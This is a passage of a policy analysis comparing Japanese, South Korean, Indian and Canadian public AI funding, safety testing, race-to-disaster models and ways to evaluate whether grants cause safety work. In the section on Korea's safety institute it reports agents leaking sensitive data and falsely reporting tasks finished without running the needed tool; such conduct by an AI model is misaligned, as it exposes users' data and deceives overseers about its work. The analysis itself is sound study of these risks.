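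GENIAC has also funded safety research under other names. The July 2025 list includes a company developing a fact-checking model. One of the earlier projects in NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発* ("Development of post-5G information and communication systems") is a model designed to hallucinate much less, for business uses that demand precision. The developers of both projects chose to work on reliability, and customers would probably have paid for that work.

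In its announcements, METI names the projects that won support but does not mention any that lost it over safety. Because the funding lasts only six months, METI has little chance to withdraw it, and its leverage comes mainly from deciding who gets into the next round.

### One national model for Japan

On 30 June 2026 METI chose a single group to build a national foundation model for robots. The group will receive 387.3 billion yen in the first year, according to a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). That is about 46 times what METI first set aside for GENIAC's compute. Total support could reach 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, with later payments tied to progress, according to Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026).

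The main recipient is Noetra, a new company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Its partner is AIST, the national research institute that supplied one of the GENIAC-PRIZE's safety judges. Noetra will build the models, and AIST will do the more exploratory research. Noetra will first use computers run by providers in Japan. It plans its own facility with about 27,500 Nvidia processors, due to open in June 2028, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*.

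This is a commissioned contract, which gives the state more control than a subsidy would. Under NEDO's call for the project, NEDO will own the intellectual property in the models themselves, so no single company can keep them from the rest of Japanese industry. NEDO is paying the full cost because, according to its basic plan, no private company in Japan could easily afford enough processors alone, and foreign export controls could suddenly change the market for such models.

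NEDO used this control to require applicants to respect the intellectual property in data and existing models, prevent technology from leaking abroad, set numerical performance targets and plan how other companies would use the result. Applicants earned extra points if they held official certificates for supporting working parents or women's careers. Large emitters of greenhouse gases generally had to have an outside body verify their past emissions figures.

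None of the selection criteria requires an outside test of the model's safety. The closest is a requirement to identify the main risks to the plan, but NEDO's examples are technology, data and compute, which suggests it meant risks to the schedule. The contract also has special terms, which could include a safety requirement.

Outside experts will review the project every year from fiscal 2026 and can recommend changing its goals or ending it. They will judge the performance of the model that Noetra plans to release and consider technical trends in Japan and abroad. For now, NEDO expects to use well-known benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and the handling of images and other data. A committee will revise these measures each year, so it could add safety to them without rewriting the plan.

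It would make sense to test the models before the first release. According to NEDO's project summary, Noetra will publish the models' trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, within Japan while the project is still under way. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them after somebody finds a fault, so a test is much more useful before release than after it.

AIST could help with such a test. It already has a programme that uses simulated workplaces to study how to stop robots from injuring the people they work with. But AIST is now also a partner in building the national model, so a favourable verdict from it would be less credible than one from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which belongs to a different agency.

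NEDO would also find it hard to punish a bad safety result. Because it funds only one group, cutting off the money would stop the national project, and the companies know this. They would be more likely to believe a smaller threat, such as delaying the release of one version.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest for a national foundation model in June 2025. It chose five teams and planned to drop the weakest. The ministry wanted models that could perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The project's budget is about 530 billion won, according to Yoon (2026), in *"전 국민 무료" 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스* ("'Free for everyone': the AI service from the Korean government").

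Teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage passed the first evaluation in January 2026, as Asia Business Daily reported. Another startup, Motif Technologies, joined late, but the ministry eliminated it in August and kept the other three. Each of those three teams was to receive the use of processors worth about 40 billion won for six months, according to Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* ("120 billion won of processors for three 'national AI' teams").

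Ahn's report of the ministry's briefing gives the scoring for that second stage:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

The evaluation did not score safety separately. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and 15 from a Korean public agency's tests. Seo (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* ("Upset in the national model project's global benchmark test"), describes the nine tests that make up the index. They cover office work, banking tasks, programming, science, physics, difficult general questions and long documents. One test measures both how much a model knows and how often it gives false information, so the index gives some credit for reliability. The index does not test whether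 a model resists attack, helps people build weapons or pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The ministry did not publish a breakdown of the experts' 35 points, so they may have considered safety. It said Motif was eliminated, and so lost its support, because its model had scored lower on usability and practical use, which both concern adoption.

Motif had easily the best result on the international index, with 47 points out of 100 against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. If the ministry converted these scores in proportion, Motif's lead over LG was worth:

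(47 − 31) × 25/100 = 4 points

The users' scores alone could cancel that lead. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. One or more teams had also been accused of tuning their models to the published tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry left the issue out of the scores.

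With gaps this small, even five points for safety might have changed which team was eliminated. But a team with a dangerous model could still make up the lost points with better programming scores. A minimum safety standard would prevent this, just as NEDO's patent contest did not let a strong proposal make up for a poor prototype.

The contest's rules may change again before it finishes. Yu (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* ("Will the 'national AI' contest change again?") that a vice-minister was reconsidering the format in August, after earlier changes to the criteria and the number of teams. The ministry still expects to pick two finalists in February 2027. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it also plans a separate programme for more advanced models from March, worth 4.7 trillion won. That is almost nine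 times the contest's budget. Teams that expect the format to change have less reason to invest in anything the current rules don't reward, which includes most safety work.

### Who tests the Korean models

South Korea tests AI models for safety separately from the contest. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a research institute that answers to the same science ministry. According to the newspaper *Electronic Times* (2026), the safety institute tests Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities related to cyberattacks, national security and independent action by agents.

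The institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* ("An end to opaque evaluations") that the institute published the models' names and what it had tested, but almost no results. A model by the internet company Kakao was a rare exception. People in the industry told Lee that the institute worried about exposing how far Korean models, including those in the national project, lagged behind the big foreign ones.

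If they are right, promotion is clearly getting in the way of safety information. The ministry has spent heavily on the national models and would be embarrassed by a bad result from its own institute. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has since promised to publish nearly everything unless the company refuses, but a company with a bad result has the most reason to refuse. The ministry could remove this exception for the national models by making publication a condition of receiving the free processors.

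The institute's first detailed report, published in June 2026, shows what such publication would offer. The institute and Singapore jointly tested agents and found that they sometimes looked up or passed on sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Some agents reported that they had finished a task without running the tool they needed. The report labels the models A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent cannot tell from it which ones did this.

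The need for results will grow if the government carries out its plan to give every citizen a free AI service, which Yoon says it hoped to launch by the end of 2026. Millions of people who get a model from the state will probably assume that somebody has checked it, whereas a few thousand programmers can learn its faults by experience.

### How governments divide the money

Safety is a tiny part of these budgets on most measures, but the share depends heavily on what one compares it with.

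| Country | Safety money | Total for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, IndiaAI Mission | 204.6 million rupees | 103.7 billion rupees | 0.20% |
| Canada, 2024 AI package | C$50 million | C$2.4 billion | 2.1% |
| Japan, GENIAC-PRIZE safety pool | 220 million yen | 780 million yen, the whole prize | 28% |
| Japan, the same pool | 220 million yen | 387.3 billion yen, the national model's first year | 0.06% |
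| Japan, the pool plus NEDO's contract for safety testing methods | 1.62 billion yen | 387.3 billion yen | 0.42% |

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Indian budgets are in crore, or tens of millions of rupees. The mission's total is 10,371.92 crore, of which 20.46 crore is for a part called Safe and Trusted AI:

20.46/10,371.92 = 0.20%

Compute received 4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the total and 223 times as much as safety. Canada announced its package in April 2024, with C$2 billion for compute and C$50 million for a national AI safety institute:

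50/2,400 = 2.1%

Canada's share is therefore about ten times India's. Much of the difference comes from the institute, which a country could just as easily fund from another budget. The two Japanese comparisons with the national model set fiscal 2025 money against a fiscal 2026 award, so they show scale rather than shares of a single budget. The Indian and Canadian figures cover several years.

Safety spending can also fall under other budget lines. Japan's figures leave out its AI Safety Institute, AIST's work on robots, and the GENIAC grants for models that hallucinate less. Noetra's engineers will surely do some testing too, if only to make the product work. Japan's true safety share must therefore be above 0.06%, though nobody can say by how much without a breakdown of the research institutes' budgets. Safety spending can also be overstated, because money labelled as safety can pay for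 products that companies were going to build anyway.

India's small safety budget went mostly to universities and their partners. The government chose eight projects in a first round and five in a second. They include methods to make a model forget data it should not have learned, reduce bias, audit algorithms and detect faked voices and videos. Nearly all of this work is on making products reliable and lawful, with some on security and little or none on alignment. If the whole safety budget went to these 13 projects, each would receive about 16 million rupees, or less than $200,000.

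That is enough for a small team to build a prototype. The projects' results are harder to establish than their aims. The government's lists of winners show which tools it paid researchers to develop, but not whether the tools work well or whether any company or public office uses them.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A subsidy might improve safety even without a safety condition, since developers can use cheaper compute for testing as well as training. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out when this happens. Developers compete to create a powerful technology that could cause a disaster. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), which produce:

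p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is the developer's performance and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so odds of 4 mean an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each job, while α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

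A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance. In the basic version any developer can cause the disaster, so the chance that all goes well, σ, is the product of their separate chances. Each developer then tries to maximise:

σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(X_s + X_p)

The prize is worth 1 and a disaster costs the developer d.

Suppose a subsidy leads every developer to multiply both kinds of compute by c. The odds of safety then change by a factor of:

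c^(α − θ·β)

Using more compute for safety makes a safe outcome more likely, but better performance reduces that likelihood. Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is below α/β and less likely if it is above. In the following example, α and β are both 0.5, and two developers each start with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Both then double their compute without changing how they divide it.

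| θ | Change in the odds | Each developer's chance of avoiding disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% | 68% |
| 1 | × 1.00 | 80% | 64% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 77% | 59% |

In the last row, each developer uses twice as much compute for safety as before but is less safe. A government that measured only safety spending would count this as a success.

The value of θ probably differs between GENIAC's projects. Jensen and colleagues say it may be low for driverless cars, because customers won't buy a car that performs well but crashes. GENIAC supported a model for such cars, and the same reasoning might apply to surgery. For a general-purpose agent, each new ability may create ways to do harm that buyers don't notice, which would make θ higher. Nobody has measured θ well enough to say which side of the threshold a given programme is on.

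### Subsidising one developer or several

In the model, a small government subsidy to only one developer can make disaster more likely, as it can with identical developers. A very large one makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety.

Japan's decision to back one group resembles the large subsidy only within Japan. METI chose Noetra to help the country catch up with the United States and China, where the leading developers will continue regardless, so Noetra will stay under pressure to improve performance. The result also assumes that developers value performance only as a way to beat their rivals, but Noetra's owners want better robots in any case.

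South Korea's contest moves compute towards the teams that perform best. Jensen and colleagues found that if safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the more productive developer is usually safer than helping the weaker one, because the leader then feels less pressure to cut corners. If θ is very high, however, subsidising nobody is safer. In these comparisons the favoured developer pays half price, the same discount GENIAC gave large firms.

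Subsidising the more careful developer can also do harm if it is only slightly more worried about safety than its rival, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. The careful developer is a reliable choice only if the winner of the race alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them, so these results are not proven. They also assume that developers choose once, cannot leave the race, and know exactly what their rivals believe. The first two assumptions do not hold in an elimination contest. A Korean team had to survive the August cut to receive any compute in September, which gave it an extra reason to put performance and usability ahead of safety in the months before.

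Compute is the only input in the model, so engineers' time is assumed to be free. This assumption fits automated testing, which needs a lot of processing, better than it fits alignment theory, which mostly needs people. Cheap processors don't help a laboratory with alignment theory if it can't hire the researchers.

Developers get the discount whatever they do about safety, which is the biggest omission for public policy. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work study cheaper compute in return for a promised level of safety. A government could start more simply by reserving part of the money for testers it chooses. One per cent of Noetra's first-year award would be 3.9 billion yen, almost 18 times the GENIAC-PRIZE's safety pool. The testers would still need the power to delay a release, because Noetra could otherwise publish the weights the day after accepting their report.

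## Whether the programmes cause what they promise

NEDO gave final safety awards worth 180 million yen to six projects, an average of 30 million each. If the winners would have built all six products anyway, the prizes paid for no extra safety work. If only one was built because of the contest, taxpayers paid 180 million yen for that one product. The same uncertainty about cause applies to every grant and subsidy, and to ministers' further claim that safety work makes people trust AI and therefore use it.

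### Why a list of winners is not enough

To measure additionality, researchers need a stand-in for what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe. Unsuccessful applicants are the obvious choice, but winners usually had better projects to begin with:

gap between winners and losers = effect of the money + winners' head start

Suppose 80% of funded applicants finish a safety tool and 50% of rejected applicants do. If 70% of the funded applicants would have finished without the funding, it accounts for only 10 points of the 30-point gap.

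Counting papers or products has the same weakness, and several programmes can also count the same paper or product. According to NEDO's catalogue, the prize-winner Layer 8 grew out of Mitou Advanced, another public programme. RAYVEN, which won a trial award, had already won the top prize at a METI-supported demonstration day for entrepreneurs.

One better method compares applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. If officials rank 20 proposals and the money runs out after the tenth, the tenth and eleventh are probably about equally good. A later difference within many such pairs is good evidence of what the money did. That evidence applies only to borderline projects, though, and the best proposals might have found other funders anyway.

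A lottery among near-equal proposals gives even cleaner evidence, though a small one can detect large effects but not modest ones. Suppose a funder picks 20 out of 40 proposals by lot, and 90% of the winning projects and 40% of the losing ones go ahead. The gap is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25 to 75. If 80% of the losing projects go ahead instead, the gap is 10 points and the interval runs from about −12 to 32, which is too wide to be much use.

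Both methods suit grants better than prizes. A prize influences people before anyone has won it, and the losers may have worked just as hard because of it. Comparing winners with losers therefore measures the effect of receiving the money, but the funder mostly wants to know the effect of offering it. To measure that, researchers need to compare fields or years with and without a prize, or find dated records of what entrants had before the contest opened.

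### Small grants for energy firms

The economist Sabrina Howell used the funding line to study US Department of Energy grants in *Financing Innovation* (2017) and a report, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019). Small firms competed for grants of up to $150,000, meant to fund about nine months of work on proving an idea. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million more. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two winners, and officials ranked the applicants without knowing where the line would fall.

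The later report covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of the first grant | Effect of the second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | +250%, from an average of 12 | +100%, from an average of 20 |
| Employees | +19% | No clear effect |
| Payroll | +29% | No clear effect |
| Revenue | +15% | No clear effect |

The first grant also raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to an early draft of the work, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014).

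At the maximum grant sizes, the first grant produced about 20 extra citation-weighted patents per $100,000 and the second about two. The second figure may be too high. Too few firms applied for the second grant to compare those near the funding line, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. Almost 40% of first-stage winners didn't apply for the second grant, and NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research, reports signs that the weaker firms were the ones that applied. These findings raise doubts about schemes like Britain's systemic safety grants, which planned to use small grants to find projects for larger ones.

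The first grant helped young firms and firms short of money the most. Its effect on patents was about 20% smaller for each grant a firm had won before. Howell concluded that the government's endorsement probably did not explain the results, so the money itself is the likelier cause.

If safety firms behave like energy firms, NEDO may have spent its money best on the trial awards to startups, although each was worth less than a quarter of Howell's first grant. The two NTT companies, which received 60% of the safety money, were not short of cash. But patents and revenue are poor measures of safety, since a firm can patent a guardrail and sell it widely without preventing much harm. Howell also studied only for-profit firms with fewer than 500 employees, so we can learn little from her results about mathematicians working on alignment at universities.

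### Medals for farm machinery

The best evidence on prizes is much older. The Royal Agricultural Society of England offered medals and money for new farm machines at its annual shows. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 and compared them with British patents.

Organisers may offer prizes in fields that are already advancing quickly, which makes it hard to tell whether the prizes caused the progress. Between 1856 and 1872, however, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a three-year cycle it had fixed in 1855. A rise in harvester patents whenever harvesters had their turn is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

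In those years an extra medal raised the number of patents in its category by an estimated 8%, and an extra gold medal by 12% to 16%. Doubling the prize money raised the number by less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the whole century, so the evidence for an effect comes largely from those 17 years.

The cash prizes covered only about a third of the price of a single winning machine. Inventors wanted the society's approval because it helped them sell, and it was valuable because the tests were hard. Engineers tried reapers on working farms and measured how much force it took to pull a plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for sheaf-binding machines because none worked well enough. The society kept the competition open and gave the medal to an improved machine the following year. NEDO also withheld its main patent prizes, but then dropped the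 theme.

A safety contest might likewise work with less cash if buyers respected its tests. But if entrants could choose easy tests for themselves, the medal would help to sell products that nobody had properly checked.

Some of the extra patents may also have displaced other inventions. The 2011 working paper concluded that inventors moving between fields could not explain the increase, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), says that such movement explains part of it. Inventors may also have held back machines until their category was eligible for a prize. For AI safety, movement between fields is probably the more serious problem, because a programme could draw researchers away from alignment.

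Another British society, the Royal Society of Arts, at first refused prizes to patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit* finds that inventors with something valuable to sell typically patented it and ignored the prizes. That is bad for a society that wants to attract the best inventions, but a safety funder might welcome it, since products that sell well need public money least. NEDO could reserve a prize for work that entrants give away, though this would probably deter some capable companies.

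### New teams in a car contest

For *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues studied a modern $10 million contest for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They observed events as they happened, and interviewed and surveyed the participants.

MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles in a prize competition. Together they spent far more than the prize money, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many said winning was not a major reason for taking part. They also wanted publicity, new markets or fun.

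Heavy spending doesn't prove additionality, because a team may have been building its car already. *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, Campbell's thesis on the same contest, offers a better clue: 35% of the teams had not existed before. These teams weren't established carmakers collecting a reward for an existing product, but without a comparison group, nobody can say what their members would have done otherwise. NEDO, whose three main safety winners were all established companies, could easily publish the same figure for its entrants.

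### Dating the safety winners

NEDO accepted existing products in the safety theme. The prize can't have prompted anyone to create products that existed before the call of 9 May 2025, although the contest may have improved them.

NTT Docomo Business's guardrail, chakoshi, existed before the call. Arai, Matsui and colleagues described it in *chakoshi*, a paper for a Japanese conference that was online by 12 March 2025, eight weeks before the call. They had adapted one of Google's open models to catch harmful text in Japanese, with an average F1 score of at least 0.92. Users could already describe in their own words what they wanted to block. NEDO's catalogue lists this customisation and the handling of ambiguous Japanese among the entry's novel features. Both may have been new compared with rival products, but they predate the call.

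Chakoshi also had competitors. In July 2025, a language-model research centre at Japan's National Institute of Informatics listed it alongside other guardrails that worked in Japanese, from Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Japanese company Karakuri (LLMC, 2025). Several companies evidently expected to make money from such products without a prize.

*chakoshi Fine*, a later paper by largely the same team, describes a rebuilt version of the product that replaces the single model with separate defences against different risks, much like the prize entry. The prize could have contributed at most the difference between the two versions. The team might have made the change anyway, because it had found that a single model struggled with several risks at once.

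The prize may have done more for openness. LLMC searched the paper titles at two Japanese conferences in 2025 and found one paper on guardrails, compared with at least 15 at a single international conference. NTT's promise to release its models, code and data could therefore be valuable, and NEDO's judges gave NTT credit for it. But the team was already publishing before the call, so it might have released some of this material without a prize.

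The start dates of the other two main winners' work are much less clear, because neither company's summary gives one. Koichi Shimose, one of NTT West's developers, spoke at a Japanese engineering conference in March 2026 about protecting voice data with a blockchain, but that talk is far too late to show when the work began. The "family tree" in NTT West's entry uses technology from another NTT company, NTT TechnoCross, so part of the system may be older than the entry.

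In Trend Micro's case, RAYVEN's summary cites a March 2025 survey in which the security firm Equixly found that 43% of major open-source MCP servers would let an attacker run commands. People were therefore already warning about these servers when NEDO asked entrants to identify risks, but Trend Micro may have started work on its remedy after the call.

Counting its trial award, chakoshi received 55 million yen, so at least a quarter of the safety money went to a product that predated the contest. The true share could be much higher. A launch after 9 May would be weak evidence that the contest prompted a product, since companies often work on products for months before announcing them. Internal records such as code histories and budget approvals would be better evidence, and NEDO could ask for them.

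One entrant seems to have responded to criticism. MetaCube, which is developing a tool to detect AI errors, wrote that its earlier proposals had been rated as hypothetical and that it had returned with a working demonstration, but it doesn't say who rated them. If the trial judges did, the contest led it to turn an idea into something people could test, which is the kind of change a prize should cause.

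### From safety to trust to use

In numbers, ministers' argument about trust looks like this:

change in adoption = change in trust × effect of trust on use

Suppose a safety programme raises the share of firms that trust AI from 40% to 50%, and trusting AI makes a firm 20 percentage points more likely to use it. Adoption then rises by 0.10 × 0.20, or two percentage points.

Opinion surveys are a weak test of whether trust leads people to adopt AI. Canada's government cited studies in which a lack of confidence kept businesses from adopting AI, but managers who have no real use for it may cite distrust because it sounds like a respectable reason. People who do use AI may have come to trust it only after good experiences with it. Surveys that follow the same people over time can help establish whether trust or use came first, especially if they also record what people do.

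Use of AI can also grow without trust. An employer may install a tool that its staff dislike, or the savings may outweigh the buyer's doubts. Chitose Robotics, an entrant in GENIAC's adoption theme, reported that its AI agent cut a robot-programming job from 32 hours to one hour and saved an average of 2.3 million yen per project. A factory could buy the agent for those savings and still check everything it did. Growth in use after a safety programme is poor evidence that the programme built trust.

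The adoption entries in NEDO's catalogue suggest why companies hesitate to adopt generative AI, although the entrants wrote them partly to sell their products. Daikin expected workers to keep using its system if it helped with more tasks, and wanted to raise the system's accuracy on real jobs from 76% to 90%. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries planned to lower users' expectations, which could increase acceptance without improving safety.

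Other entrants had obstacles that safety work could remove. The regenerative-medicine company Biomimetics Sympathies could not send unpublished research data to foreign AI services, so its partner built a system on a Japanese model. MotorAI, which sells software for designing motors, said it had resolved the security and intellectual-property problems of introducing its product. These cases support a narrower version of the ministers' argument, that fixing a particular fault lets a particular customer buy. Neither case depends on the public trusting AI, and alignment research would have made little difference to either.

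An experiment could separate the effect of safety from the effect of reassurance. An employer introducing an AI assistant for low-risk work could randomly divide its staff into three groups. The first would use the assistant without an extra guardrail, the second would have the guardrail without being told, and the third would have the guardrail and an explanation of it. The employer would then ask staff how much they trusted the assistant, record how often they used it and count the mistakes they let through. If use rose only in the group given the explanation, reassurance would have caused the increase. If that group also let more mistakes through, its members would be trusting the assistant too much.

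A trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regular use from 50% to 60%. That is feasible for a large company or a government department. The chakoshi team has already run a related trial in which people did simulated office tasks. The guardrail made no statistically detectable difference to how many tasks they got right. This is encouraging, though a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The chakoshi trial also measured whether the assistant remained useful, not whether people trusted it or chose to use it.

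### The cheapest useful evaluation

Official accounts of these programmes mostly list awards, projects and products. NEDO's catalogue, for instance, describes what entrants built but not what they would have built without the contest. It is also early to judge the results, because NEDO's two-year target for turning the first contest's entries into business runs until March 2028. Strong sales by then would still not show that the prize caused them.

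Britain could learn something about additionality much sooner, and very cheaply. Its systemic grants and the Alignment Project turned down 103 shortlisted proposals between them. The AI Security Institute could ask each of those applicants whether the project went ahead and, if so, how much smaller or later it was and who paid. Staff could check the answers against published papers and code. At half a day per proposal, this would take one person about ten weeks.

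Suppose 70% of the rejected Alignment Project proposals closest to the funding line went ahead anyway. If 70% of the winners would also have gone ahead without the funding, only 30% of the funded projects were additional, and the average cost of each additional project was £1.5 million rather than £450,000. That cost could be even higher, because the winners had stronger proposals and would probably have found other money more easily. The institute should keep its original rankings, because it would need them to identify the rejected proposals closest to the funding line.

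This would show whether the grants were paying for work that researchers could have done without them, though not whether any of the research made AI safer. NEDO could do a similar check by asking its safety entrants what they had on 9 May 2025 and what they changed afterwards. In a future contest, it could require entrants to document what they already have when they enter, and have the judges score only the improvement.

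## The costs of having the state promote AI

If promoting AI makes developers less careful, or makes officials reluctant to hear bad news about the technology, it could do more harm than a safety grant that has no effect, which only wastes money.

### Faster races

The most serious objection is that public money speeds up a race in which developers already take too little care, and that a small safety budget can't make up for this. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

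score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By cutting its safety level by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But with n equal teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

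s = μ/(e·n)

Safety can't go above 1, so the teams take full precautions if the formula gives a higher number. The table shows the risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Capabilities unknown, e = 1 | Capabilities public, e = 1 | Capabilities unknown, e = 0.5 | Capabilities public, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

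A government that pays for another national AI model adds another team to the race to develop AI. If it justifies the spending by saying it must beat other countries, it may also increase hostility with them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

In this model, safety slows developers down rather than costing them money, so a safety budget helps only if researchers find precautions that slow them down less. Suppose their work changes each team's score to c − k·s, with k below 1. The same reasoning then gives s = μ/(k·e·n). If a subsidy adds a third team to a race between two, the researchers must cut k by a third to keep the risk where it was. One good idea might achieve that for little money, so a small safety budget is not necessarily too small. But every team would have to adopt the idea, which is a good reason for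 funders to insist on open publication.

Later models differ on whether fear of disaster slows a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) it doesn't, because a disaster hurts every player no matter who causes it, so the danger cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival do so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk stops two firms from racing, although hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance of capabilities makes the race safer. Publishing benchmark scores might therefore help firms that are trying to slow down together, but make the race more dangerous if they aren't.

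Defenders of national programmes reply that countries such as Japan and Canada are too far behind to affect the leaders' pace. The race model supports them if developers know one another's capabilities. The leader's safety level is then Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If e is 1 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. That choice stays the same if a government raises the third team to 0.4, but the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 if the government raises that team to 0.8.

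In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing about their capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmarks have made the version of their model with known capabilities more realistic. A leading developer's advantage can also shrink quickly. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, and there is no sign that Japan's or Canada's programmes have put similar pressure on the leaders.

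The reply therefore works for most of the countries in this comparison, though not for the United States, whose companies lead the race. It also leaves out demand. Adoption programmes create customers, many of whom buy from the leading developers, as the teams in DARPA's contest did. One country's programme adds very little to those companies' sales, but every country could use that to excuse its own programme.

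Developers that are behind may also be less careful themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a game are only rough stand-ins for AI companies, but the result is a reason to test a national model that is trying to catch up, even if that model has no effect on the leaders.

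### One ministry with two jobs

A minister who has promised that more firms will use AI has good reason to welcome research that reassures them. A finding that a popular product is unsafe would embarrass the minister and slow adoption. Even without suppressing any results, officials can fund research on questions that are unlikely to produce alarming answers.

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the usual cautionary example of an agency that both promoted and regulated an industry. Congress created it in 1946 to develop and control atomic energy. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies, and the commission then had to encourage the new industry while licensing its reactors. During the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that its rules, including those on radiation protection, were too weak. Congress voted to abolish it in October 1974. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory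 Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over energy research, nuclear weapons and naval reactors. The House of Representatives approved the final bill by 372 votes to 1, a year after an oil crisis had made new sources of energy more urgent. Congress evidently thought it could separate promotion from safety and still promote energy.

Unlike the commission, which could license a dangerous reactor, AI safety institutes license nothing, so the comparison is limited. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out any role for the British institute in deciding whether to release a model or in certifying systems as safe. An institute under pressure could still avoid uncomfortable research or withhold bad results.

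So far, the pressure is easier to see in what institutes publish than in what they fund. The British grants went to several projects that could find reasons to use AI less, while South Korea's institute withheld most of its test results. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an order to the US government's AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do. National security may justify withholding some details, but it is also a convenient excuse for not publishing.

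The centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business. In August 2026 the department dropped its commitments to protect scientific data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter is mainly about economic statistics and the census, but a similar one from Senator Wyden's office (2026) lists the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among the bodies whose data the public relies on. By November the centre's staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

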